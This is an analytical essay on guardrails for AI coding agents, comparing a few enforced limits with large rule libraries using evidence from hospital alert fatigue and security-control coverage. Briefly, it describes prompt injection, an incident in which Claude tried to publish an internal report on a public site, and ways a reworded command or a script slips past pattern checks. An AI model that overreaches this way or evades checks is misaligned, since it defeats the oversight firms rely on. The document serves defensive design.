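# Minimal mandatory guardrails versus comprehensive rule sets for AI agents

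## What is being compared?

Guardrails are the rules and mechanisms that organisations use to limit what AI agents do on real systems, such as company code, customer databases or email accounts. A minimal set consists of a few limits that software enforces on everyone and that no team can switch off. A comprehensive set is a large library of rules that each team selects from and adjusts to its own work. Both ideas come from computer security, where the arguments are some fifty years old and concern ordinary programs and the people who run them. The question needs revisiting for agents because they choose their own actions, often hundreds in a day, and because a coding agent usually has the same permissions as the person who started it.

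### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It takes each action through a tool call. The model writes a request in a set format, for instance to run `npm test` (which runs a project's tests). The software around the model executes the command and returns the output, and the model reads the output and requests the next action. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for this surrounding software, which runs the cycle and ends it when the work is finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word in much the same way, and points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the harness together.

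The harness matters for guardrails because the model can only request actions, and the harness can refuse them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming.

An agent can do harm on its own by overreaching, which means taking an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. An attacker can also steer it through indirect prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a file in a code repository. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), treats injection as the primary threat to coding agents.

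### Where a rule can sit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an overreach by Claude inside the company. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. A firm that wants to prevent such actions can put its rule in any of four places.

The easiest place to put a rule is in the model's instructions. Coding agents read a rules file when they start work (`AGENTS.md` for many agents, `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code), and the firm can add a line that forbids sending company files to outside sites. This rule is advisory, so the model may or may not follow it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that Claude treats the file as context and may pick arbitrarily between two rules that contradict each other.

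The firm can instead require a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve or refuse one action before it runs. In Anthropic's example, the screen shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a choice between yes, yes without asking again, a switch to automatic checking, and no. The harness enforces the pause, but the protection depends on the person reading the command. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called this kind of rule a "prescript" and valued it for introducing "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

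An automatic check reviews tool calls without a person. The simplest kind compares the text of a command with patterns. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that force a prompt, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Pattern matching can miss a reworded command. A rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push`, for example, lets through `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A newer kind of check passes the tool call to a second model, a classifier, which judges whether the action breaks any of a set of rules written in ordinary prose. A classifier handles rewording better, but it can misjudge an action.

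The lowest layer is the operating system, which can confine the agent in a sandbox, a set of restrictions on a program and everything it starts. Suppose the agent writes a short script that uploads the report, then asks to run it. A pattern check examines only the request to run the script, and NVIDIA explains that once the script is running, the harness can neither monitor nor control what it does. The sandbox blocks the connection itself. But its rules are based on addresses and file paths, so it cannot tell a confidential report from a public one if both are going to a permitted site.

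### Four choices, not one

The comparison between "minimal and mandatory" and "comprehensive and configurable" rules involves four separate choices: how many rules there are, whether software enforces them or the model merely reads them, who may change them, and what applies by default. Existing products combine these choices in different ways.

The number of rules is separate from how they are enforced. Claude Code's auto mode, which runs a classifier on tool calls, has a long list of rules enforced by software. Its built-in blocks cover, among other things, production deployments, sending data outside the firm, and running a script straight from the internet, and Anthropic lets organisations add as many more rules as they like. Anthropic's own example of organisation-wide instructions has only two lines: run the code-style checker before committing, and never push directly to the main branch.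 This looks like a minimal mandatory set because it is short and developers cannot exclude it from a session, but the two lines are still only advice to the model.

Who can change a rule is another separate question. Saltzer and Schroeder called a control "discretionary" if the creator of an object may change the controls on it. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* similarly separates Codex's requirements, which users cannot override, from its managed defaults, which users can change during a session and which Codex restores at the next launch. In Claude Code's auto mode, "hard" blocks apply whatever the user wants, but a developer's personal exception can override a "soft" block that the organisation wrote. For firmer control, Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* gives a sample file that is a real example of a minimal set. The file's dozen lines stop the agent reading two sets of secret files,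 disable the mode that skips permission prompts, and make Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules.

Firms can also combine a fixed core with local variation. OpenAI (2026) reports that, for its own staff, administrators set requirements that nobody can override, and different teams try different configurations on top of them.

A firm that configures nothing still gets solid protection from Codex's defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off, writing confined to the working folder, and its own configuration folder read-only. A user can remove this protection with one command-line flag unless an administrator forbids the flag. Users cannot change Codex's requirements file, but it constrains only the settings that the administrator includes. If Codex cannot fetch requirements from the cloud and has no valid saved copy, it continues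 without them.

That last detail conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to start from no access and list what is permitted (reprinted in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *CSE 127*). A mistake in a list of permissions shows up quickly because something legitimate fails, while a mistake in a list of bans can go unnoticed for years. Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code follow the principle in unattended runs. If nobody has chosen a permission mode, the software denies any call that needs approval and has not received it.

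### A running example

A software firm has a coding agent that takes 10,000 actions a month, or about 500 each working day. Its security team proposes six enforced limits:

1. The agent may open network connections only to addresses on an approved list.
2. It may write files only inside the project folder where it is working.
3. It may not change its own configuration files, wherever they are.
4. It may use only the passwords and keys that the firm issues for the task at hand.
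5. It may not overwrite the history of a shared code repository (a "force push").
6. It may not release software to production systems.

NVIDIA considers the first three controls mandatory, and the fourth is one of six others it recommends. The last two come from auto mode's built-in soft blocks, which a user can lift by asking for the exact action. The firm would make these two absolute for the agent, but its engineers could still do both things from their own accounts. A sandbox can enforce the first three limits. The fifth and sixth should be enforced on the repository server and the release system, which can reject the agent's account however the command is worded.

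The alternative is a library of 150 rules that teams can switch on. The payments team might require the agent to ask before it edits refund code, and the data team might ban customer records from test files. Other rules cover areas such as software licences, database changes and package sources.

| Choice | Six limits | 150 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced or advisory | All enforced | Some enforced, many only text in a rules file |
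| Who may change them | The central security team | Each team |
| If a team configures nothing | All six apply | Only the rules in the starting template apply |

Two error rates determine what either option is like to use. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that a check stops, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Suppose there are about 10,000 actions a month, nearly all harmless, and each rule wrongly stops one in a thousand. One rule then causes about ten wrongful stops a month. Six cause about 60, and 150 cause about 1,500 if all are enforced and no two stop the same action. This comparison makes the six look better than they are, because a limit on all network connections will probably stop harmless actions more often than a rule about refund code. The six also miss some harmful actions. For example, an agent could copy customer records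 into a test file inside the project folder without breaking any of the six rules.

### The case for few rules

People have limited attention, and those who must judge a great many warnings stop judging them carefully, a decline known as alert fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts turned off.

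F2. The first few controls give most of the protection. NVIDIA says its three mandatory controls "mitigate the most serious attacks" that injection makes possible, and Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* passes them on to the university's developers as "non-negotiables". NVIDIA bases the claim on its red team's experience, and its guide gives no measurements. It is also not obvious which few controls to pick. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from the same team, includes secrets management among its four main measures, while the earlier list only recommends it rather than requiring it.

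People skip long lists of rules. The closest thing to a theory here is *Minimal Sufficiency and AI Governance*, an article in Communications of the ACM by Micah Beck, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee. It applies his theorem that, in layered systems such as the internet, fewer environments can support a set of common rules as it becomes logically stronger. Designers who want wide and lasting adoption should therefore choose the weakest rules that still achieve the necessary goals. However, Beck is writing about voluntary standards, and a firm can impose its six limits. Logical strength is also different from the number of rules, since one rule that bans all network access is stronger than fifty that ban fifty websites.

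F4. Simple rules are easier to check. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's "economy of mechanism", the advice to keep a design as small and simple as possible. Their reason is specific to security: ordinary use does not reveal holes in a protection mechanism, because ordinary users do not try to gain access improperly. Somebody has to find the holes by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is feasible only if it is small. However, the argument is about the mechanism, and a sandbox with a simple mechanism can still apply a very long list of permitted addresses.

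### The case for many rules

M1. Harms are varied and specific to a trade. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that general filters miss the contextual mistakes that usually lead to legal liability, such as plausible but wrong medical advice that contains no forbidden word. All three work for Luminos.AI, a company in this field. They criticize filters on what a model writes and recommend testing and monitoring, so their paper supports the claim that harms are varied and trade-specific more than it supports a rule library.

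M2. Short lists leave gaps. NVIDIA names five that remain after its three mandatory controls:

- malicious start-up scripts that the agent takes in along with a project
- flaws in the core of the operating system
- the agent's access to secrets
- faults in how products remember past approvals
- the build-up of secrets and code in long-lived sandboxes

The firm's fourth limit narrows the third gap but does not address the other four. The guide also leaves the whole problem of wrong or manipulated output to users.

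M3. Sectors differ, and NVIDIA concedes that it is hard to write lists of permitted and forbidden actions that suit everyone. Auto mode, for example, blocks pushes to the company's own code host until someone describes the local environment, because it has no other way to identify the host as trusted. SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is built on the same premise. It catalogues roughly a thousand security controls and enhancements, from which an organisation takes a baseline and tailors it to its own risks. Saltzer and Schroeder also partly support this side. Their principle of least privilege holds that every program should run with only the permissions its job requires, so a firm with many kinds of job will need many different sets of permissions.

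M4. Regulators expect coverage. Burt and colleagues warn that relying on guardrails alone exposes a company to significant liability, and they tell legal teams to ask for documentation of the other controls. NHI Management Group, which publishes security guidance, advises firms in regulated fields to start from published frameworks, add their own policy decisions, and record every exception as an accepted risk. Both call for breadth and evidence, but Burt and colleagues cite no regulation that requires a long list of rules. A firm might meet the demand with six enforced limits and a careful written account of how it handles everything else.

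## What happens to attention as warnings multiply?

The evidence on alert fatigue, the first argument for few rules, comes mostly from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert about an allergy, a duplicate prescription or a dangerous interaction with another drug. The doctor either cancels the order or overrides the alert, usually by clicking past it. The software logs the choice, so researchers can count overrides across hundreds of thousands of orders. A permission prompt puts a developer in much the same position, because it interrupts other work, usually concerns something harmless and can be dismissed with one click.

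### Why people stop reading

Alert fatigue weakens people's response to important warnings as well as trivial ones, according to *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025). It can have several causes, each with a different remedy.

One effect of repeated warnings is habituation: without deciding to, people react less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians click past true alerts too. Designers can slow habituation by changing how a warning looks or showing it less often.

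Workload is a separate problem. A doctor with a full ward may not have time to read every warning properly, even if all of them are correct. Better-designed warnings help a little, but the main remedy is to show fewer of them or give people more time.

People also learn how often a warning is true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave volunteers a task and interrupted it with alarms of differing reliability. About nine in ten volunteers matched their responses to the alarms' reliability, answering often when the alarms were usually true and seldom when they were usually false. This is a fairly sensible use of experience, so telling people to pay more attention probably won't change it much, but making the alarms more accurate should.

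In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of workload and repetition using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by another 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. General workload had no detectable effect, and clinicians did not gradually tire of a newly introduced alert. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders probably involve sicker patients and harder decisions. Still, the results suggest that repeating reminders and giving many in one visit reduce acceptance more than general workload does.

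### The arithmetic of rare harm

Even a good check produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 of the software firm's 10,000 monthly agent actions are harmful, and the firm buys a check that flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. The check flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and just under 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The reviewers get about 508 alerts, of which 1.8% are true.

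If the vendor cuts the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that the check flags) from 5% to 0.4%, the check still finds 9 harmful actions but raises only about 40 false alerts. The share of alerts that are true rises to 18%.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a month | True alerts a month | Share of alerts that are true | Alerts each working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499 | 9 | 1.8% | 25 |
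| 0.4% | 40 | 9 | 18% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.09% | 9 | 9 | 50% | about 1 |

In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *h* the share of harmful actions that the check flags, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are true = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the share of alerts that are true depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would increase that share at the noisy setting only from 1.8% to 2.0%. To make half of its alerts true, the check would have to flag fewer than one harmless action in 1,100. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the same reasoning to software that looks for intruders on computer networks and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

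Hospital alerts are right more often than the noisy check in this example, which is right 1.8% of the time. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review by the US government health agency AHRQ, cites earlier work in which between 8% and 83% of alerts were clinically relevant, with most results between 20% and 40%. The highest figures came from systems that took account of the patient's other illnesses or laboratory results. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, the researchers judged that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. A firm that uses the noisy check is therefore giving its reviewers a harder task than the one doctors already do badly.

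A more sensitive check can also stop fewer harmful actions. Suppose a quiet check flags only 6 of the 10 harmful actions, and reviewers act correctly on 80% of its true alerts. They stop 4.8 harmful actions a month on average. The noisy check flags 9, so it stops more only if reviewers act correctly on more than 53% of the true alerts among its 508. Whether they would has to be measured.

### How often doctors override alerts

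In hospitals, people usually click past most warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of drug-interaction alerts. Labeling alerts by severity does not reliably prevent this. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe between 2019 and 2021.

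An override can be the right decision, though these figures are often quoted as evidence that doctors do not pay attention. When pharmacists at the same teaching hospital reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of blood-thinning drugs produced 49.8% of the alerts. The system searched too wide a span of time for overlapping drugs and did not use relevant patient data, such as heart-rhythm measurements. Across the 23 studies in the systematic review, the share of interaction overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

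An override rate does not measure attention, because a doctor who reads every alert with perfect care will still override 91% of them if only one in eleven deserves action. The high approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts has the same limitation, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. To find out whether people are reading the alerts, researchers need to know how people responded to the ones that deserved action.

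Alerts can improve prescribing even when clinicians override most of them. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. This evidence is weaker than the total suggests, because only 8 of the 13 randomised trials showed a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 before-and-after and time-series studies. Most of the studies also failed the reviewers' quality criteria. For instance, only 12 of those 56 allowed for seasonal changes. Still, when alerts are frequent, even a low acceptance rate can change many orders. At Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, staff accepted alerts on only 5.3% of the orders that triggered them, which amounted to 3,249 cancelled orders in five months.

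### Is the problem the number of alerts or their accuracy?

A firm should cut its list of rules if alerts fail because there are too many. If they fail because too many are false, it should fix or remove the inaccurate rules but can keep a long list of accurate ones. Researchers cannot separate these two causes in most hospital studies, because removing the least useful alerts both reduces the number of alerts and raises their average accuracy.

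The software at Bayview hospital used to warn staff about both "severe" and "intermediate" drug interactions. In January 2014 the hospital turned off the intermediate warnings, expecting this to remove about three quarters of interaction alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers et al., 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after, covering more than 240,000 orders in each period.

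| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered at least one alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Of those, orders that staff cancelled | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Interaction alerts accepted* | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted* | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy alerts accepted* | 21.4% | 17.9% |

*Orders that triggered a single alert only.

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but this may not mean that staff read them more carefully. The hospital's records did not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison of severe alerts alone might have shown no difference. A rough calculation supports their doubt. After the change, staff accepted 175 of 4,461 severe alerts. If they had accepted the same number of severe alerts before the change, the remaining 223 acceptances would have come from about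 14,800 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. The average could therefore have risen simply because the hospital removed the alerts that staff were least likely to accept.

The other alert types give a cleaner test, since the hospital did not change the rules for duplicates or allergies. Once there were fewer interaction alerts, acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed the same and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly. If the volume of alerts had been wearing staff out, they should have paid more attention to both types. Alerts on 16% of orders may still have been too many. Or staff may have learned how useful each type of alert was and had no reason to change their minds about duplicates. The software warned about a duplicate whenever a doctor reordered a drug from the past 24 hours, even if doctors commonly reorder that drug several times a day.

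The evidence for tiering, which means presenting alerts differently according to their severity, is weaker than it first appears. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same database of drug interactions. One hospital blocked the most severe combinations, interrupted the doctor for moderate ones, and showed the mildest as information only. The other interrupted the doctor in the same way for all of them. Doctors at the tiered hospital complied with 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other, but this isn't evidence of attention because they had to remove one of the drugs to proceed. The moderate alerts are a fairer comparison because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors complied with 29% of these alerts with tiers and 10% without.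 The hospitals had different staff and patients, so tiering may not explain the whole gap.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later made the opposite change. It had spent years tailoring its own system, with tiers, hard stops and a filtered list of drug interactions, but in 2015 it switched to a commercial product that lacked most of that tailoring. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared three months under each system in the same three units. The share of patients with at least one overridden alert rose from 37% to 90%, and the override rate for interaction alerts from 72.9% to 97.0%.

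Wong and colleagues also tracked particular drug combinations through the change, which comes closer to holding accuracy constant. Doctors overrode 67% of alerts about combining the heart drug amiodarone with other drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm under the old system, and 98% under the new one. For two other drugs in the same kind of combination, the rate rose from 68% to 93% and from 73% to 96%. Doctors responded less to a warning about the same danger when it arrived among many others. However, the new system also gathered all the alerts at the moment of signing, where a doctor could dismiss several at once, and it triggered these particular alerts more often, perhaps in less risky cases. The comparison shows that an alert's surroundings matter, but not how much of the change came from the number of alerts alone.

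A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units offers better evidence that tailoring alerts changes what patients receive. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, describes a system that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. The units started using it at different times. High-risk combinations fell by 12%, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from AONL, an American association of nurse leaders. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so the 12% combines the effect of removing poor alerts with the effect of introducing good ones where there had been none.

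Filtering also seems to go with higher acceptance outside intensive care. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied primary-care practices that had already screened out unimportant interactions. Doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, about ten times the rate at Bayview. Because the doctors, software and patients all differed, the comparison only hints at the effect of filtering.

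The studies suggest that attention falls mainly because warnings are inaccurate, though crowding has a real but smaller effect. That weakens the simplest argument for a minimal set, because more rules don't necessarily produce more warnings. If the firm's 150 rules each fire once a year, reviewers see 12 or 13 alerts a month. One carelessly written rule that requires confirmation before every network connection could produce more than that in a morning.

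It also suggests checking whether a new rule's alerts would be true more often than the existing ones. Suppose a new rule would catch one more harmful action a month but also raise ten false alerts, so that 9% of its alerts are true. Adding it to the noisy check from the earlier example raises the share of true alerts from 1.8% to 1.9%, but adding it to the quieter one lowers the share from 18% to about 17%. A firm with better existing checks should therefore set a higher standard for new ones.

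### Security alarms and browser warnings

Security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers, have the same problem with much rarer harms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The figure in the title is the analysts' estimate, not a count. Many of the alarms they called false were "benign triggers", the paper's term for alarms that detect exactly what they were built to detect but have a legitimate cause.

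An alarm for bulk file copying may go off during a scheduled backup, wasting ten minutes of an analyst's time even though the detector worked correctly. A better detector would not help, because only someone who knows the organisation's routines can tell the backup from a theft. Agents will trigger many such alarms, since deleting a database is a disaster in one folder and routine cleanup in another. This supports the comprehensive side on one point, which is that local teams need some way to adjust the rules. Otherwise, a central list will keep flagging their ordinary work.

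Many people heed security warnings in their browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a tenth of Firefox's. This was a surprise at the time because smaller laboratory studies had led many researchers to think that users ignore nearly all such warnings.

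When the warning was instead that the browser could not verify a site's identity, users clicked through 70% of the time in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. Differences in accuracy probably explain part of the gap between the types of warning. Honest but badly configured sites cause most identity warnings, whereas a browser warns of malicious software only when the site is on a list of known dangers.

Both browsers were warning about the same kind of fault, so accuracy does not easily explain the gap between them. Firefox made users go through more steps to continue and, by default, remembered their exceptions, while Chrome repeated the warning for the same site. The browsers' users may also differ. Felt and colleagues tested the effect of design in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). When they rewrote Chrome's identity warning and made the safe choice prominent, the share of users who turned back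 rose by nearly 30 percentage points. Users understood the new warning little better than the old one, so making the safe choice prominent seems to have influenced people who did not follow the explanation.

Browser users who see a warning can usually turn back with little inconvenience because another site will do, whereas a doctor still has to treat the patient and a developer using a coding agent still has to finish the task. The browser results show that alert fatigue is avoidable, but developers under deadline will probably choose the safe option less often than browser users did.

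### Do hard stops do better?

The person at the screen cannot simply click past a hard stop, so it does not depend on attention in the same way. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the best-known test, a randomised trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already telephoned anyone who ordered the two together, yet some clinicians kept doing so.

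The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. One group kept the telephone calls. In the other, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because a clinician could get past it by telephoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

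The block changed behaviour a great deal. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the comparison group that would have triggered the alert. By contrast, AHRQ cites an earlier trial in which an ordinary clickable alert for drugs that interact with warfarin had no effect. The block's effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end. A block can evidently become less effective over time if people learn how to get round it.

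The trial ended early because the block also delayed or prevented treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive measure. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. These four were about one in thirteen of the 52 patients involved in the alerts. The medical records showed no resulting infection or blood clot, but the university's ethics board considered the problems serious enough to stop the trial. The board had at first questioned whether the study was ethical because it was sure the block would work and worried about withholding it from the comparison group.

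It is still unclear whether the block did more good than harm. The researchers counted the treatment delays but did not review the records of patients who received both drugs, so they could not tell how many bleeds the block had prevented. An organisation that blocks an agent's actions can easily make the opposite mistake, counting the attacks it stopped but not the work it delayed.

Other studies of hard stops are mostly favourable. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers et al., 2018) reviewed 32 studies, most of which reported improvements. Four studies compared hard stops with alerts that users could override by giving a reason, and hard stops did better in three. No study compared how often patients came to harm under the two designs. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* quotes some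 of the review's less encouraging findings. Of ten studies that asked about users' experience, three reported poor acceptance and workarounds. At one hospital, staff avoided a note template because it contained a hard stop. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block, which is worse than an ordinary override because it leaves a false record.

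The strength of a hard stop also depends on who can lift it. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist to override a drug interaction alert. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) found in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that doctors overrode 65.3% of alerts. That rate is lower than in many hospitals where doctors can override alerts by clicking a button, but overrides were still common even with a second person involved. Some were presumably justified, but the rate doesn't show how many.

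Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied an academic health centre that turned its hard stops into warnings when it installed a new records system. Drug combinations that the old system had blocked outright now produced an alert that doctors could dismiss. Over a year, doctors overrode 193 of these alerts, or 87.3%. Reviewers who checked the charts judged that one of the 193 overrides was appropriate.

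This is the strongest hospital evidence for a short list of enforced limits. The old hard stops had been almost entirely correct, but once they became optional, doctors overrode them nearly as often as the other alerts. The number of other alerts probably contributed. The former hard stops made up only about 220 of the study's 16,011 interaction alerts, or roughly one in 72, so a doctor had little reason to expect that the next alert would be one of them. For the other interactions, reviewers judged 68.7% of the overrides they sampled appropriate, so blocking those interactions would mostly have stopped sensible treatment.

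Among reviewed cases where the patient received the drugs, reviewers found that the drugs caused harm in 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues had found no harm after 43 overrides in Boston where the patient received a combination the system labelled as contraindicated, but a sample that small could easily miss harm at these rates.

The Philadelphia trial and the former hard stops both suggest that an action should be blocked only if it is almost never the right thing to do. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, Strom said that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously". He gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The combination of warfarin and the antibiotic was less suitable for a hard stop because some patients urgently need both.

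The firm's six limits differ in the same way. An agent almost never has a good reason to change its own configuration files, so the firm can block that with little risk of stopping useful work. Legitimate tasks will sometimes need a network address outside the approved list, so the firm needs somebody who can add one within minutes. In Philadelphia, two patients waited three days even though their clinicians could telephone a pharmacist.

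## How much protection do the first few security controls give?

A short list of enforced limits is worthwhile only if it stops most of the harm. NVIDIA believes that it does but offers no measurements. Researchers in older fields of computer security have measured the protection that security controls give. They have counted the attack techniques that a set of controls covers, checked known software flaws against a short list of controls, and compared firms' insurance claims.

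### Counting attack techniques

The best-known count comes from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit. Its CIS Controls cover 18 broad areas of work, divided into 153 specific steps called safeguards. CIS sorts the safeguards into three Implementation Groups, each adding to the one before.

| Implementation Group | Safeguards added | Running total | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
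| 1 | 56 | 56 | Organisations with little security expertise, against general, untargeted attacks |
| 2 | 74 | 130 | Organisations that run IT for several departments with different risks |
| 3 | 23 | 153 | Organisations with security experts and sensitive data, against sophisticated attacks |

CIS's *Guide to Implementation Groups (IG)* (2024) advises every organisation to start with the first group of safeguards, then add the others according to its size, data, resources and threats. This group contains the cheapest and easiest ones, which are not necessarily those that stop the most attacks.

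CIS estimated the protection separately, in its Community Defense Model. The second version, from 2021, relies on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US research organisation MITRE maintains. CIS used industry threat reports to identify the five most common types of attack and the techniques each one uses. It then matched its safeguards to the general defences MITRE suggests against each technique, and counted the share of techniques that a given group of safeguards defends against. CIS published the coverage figures below, and the last two columns divide the added coverage by the number of safeguards.

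| Techniques counted | Covered by first 56 | Covered by all 153 | Points per safeguard, first 56 | Points per safeguard, other 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five attack types | 77% | 91% | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Ransomware only | 78% | 92% | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| All of ATT&CK | 74% | 86% | 1.32 | 0.12 |

By this measure, an average safeguard in the first group adds roughly ten times as much coverage as a later one, which is the best numerical support for the idea that a few controls give most of the protection. The later safeguards look more valuable when measured by how much of the remaining gap they close. The first group leaves 23% of the techniques in the top five attack types uncovered and the full set leaves 9%, so the other 97 safeguards close about three fifths of the gap.

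### Does the curve hold up?

Some of the steepness comes from the order of counting. If a safeguard in the first group and one in the second both defend against a technique, the first group gets all the credit. Suppose that each technique the full set covers has four matching safeguards, scattered at random among the 153. If a firm then picks 56 safeguards out of a hat, the chance that it misses all four is

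(97 × 96 × 95 × 94) / (153 × 152 × 151 × 150) ≈ 16%.

The random 56 would therefore cover 84% of the techniques that the full set covers, or 77% of all techniques, which matches the first group's actual score. The figure of four is invented, but the example shows that overlap alone can give a short list most of the full set's coverage. This is encouraging for short lists in general, but it weakens the evidence that CIS chose the right 56.

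Coverage per safeguard also undervalues preparatory work. An inventory of equipment and software may not count as a defence against any ATT&CK technique, but Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* points out that organisations need one to apply other safeguards successfully.

The percentages also depend on the mapping. CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model* describes the first version of the model, in which the first group covered about 62% of techniques. CIS (2020) put the full set at 83%. A year later the figures were 74% and 86%, so the gap between the first group and the full set shrank from 21 points to 12. In the meantime CIS had enlarged the first group from 43 safeguards to 56 and moved to a newer edition of ATT&CK, and the two versions may have counted slightly differently. CIS launched another update in September 2026. According to CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026), the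 update adds an analysis of when in an attack each safeguard acts, and the first group is still the recommended starting point.

CIS is assessing its own product, and its mapping of safeguards to attack techniques assumes that every safeguard works. CIS (2021) reports that the first group of safeguards covers 83% of the techniques in targeted intrusions but only 77% of those in malware attacks, even though CIS intends the group for untargeted attacks. These percentages don't reflect how skilled or persistent the attacker is.

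How much protection the safeguards give depends heavily on whether the attacker keeps trying. Suppose an attack needs three techniques in a row, the attacker picks each at random from the full range, and a covered technique always fails. With the first group of safeguards, about 1.2% of attacks succeed (0.23³). With all 153, about 0.07% succeed (0.09³). Few firms would pay for 97 more safeguards to get that reduction. But an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get past either set, as long as each stage of the attack has at least one uncovered technique.

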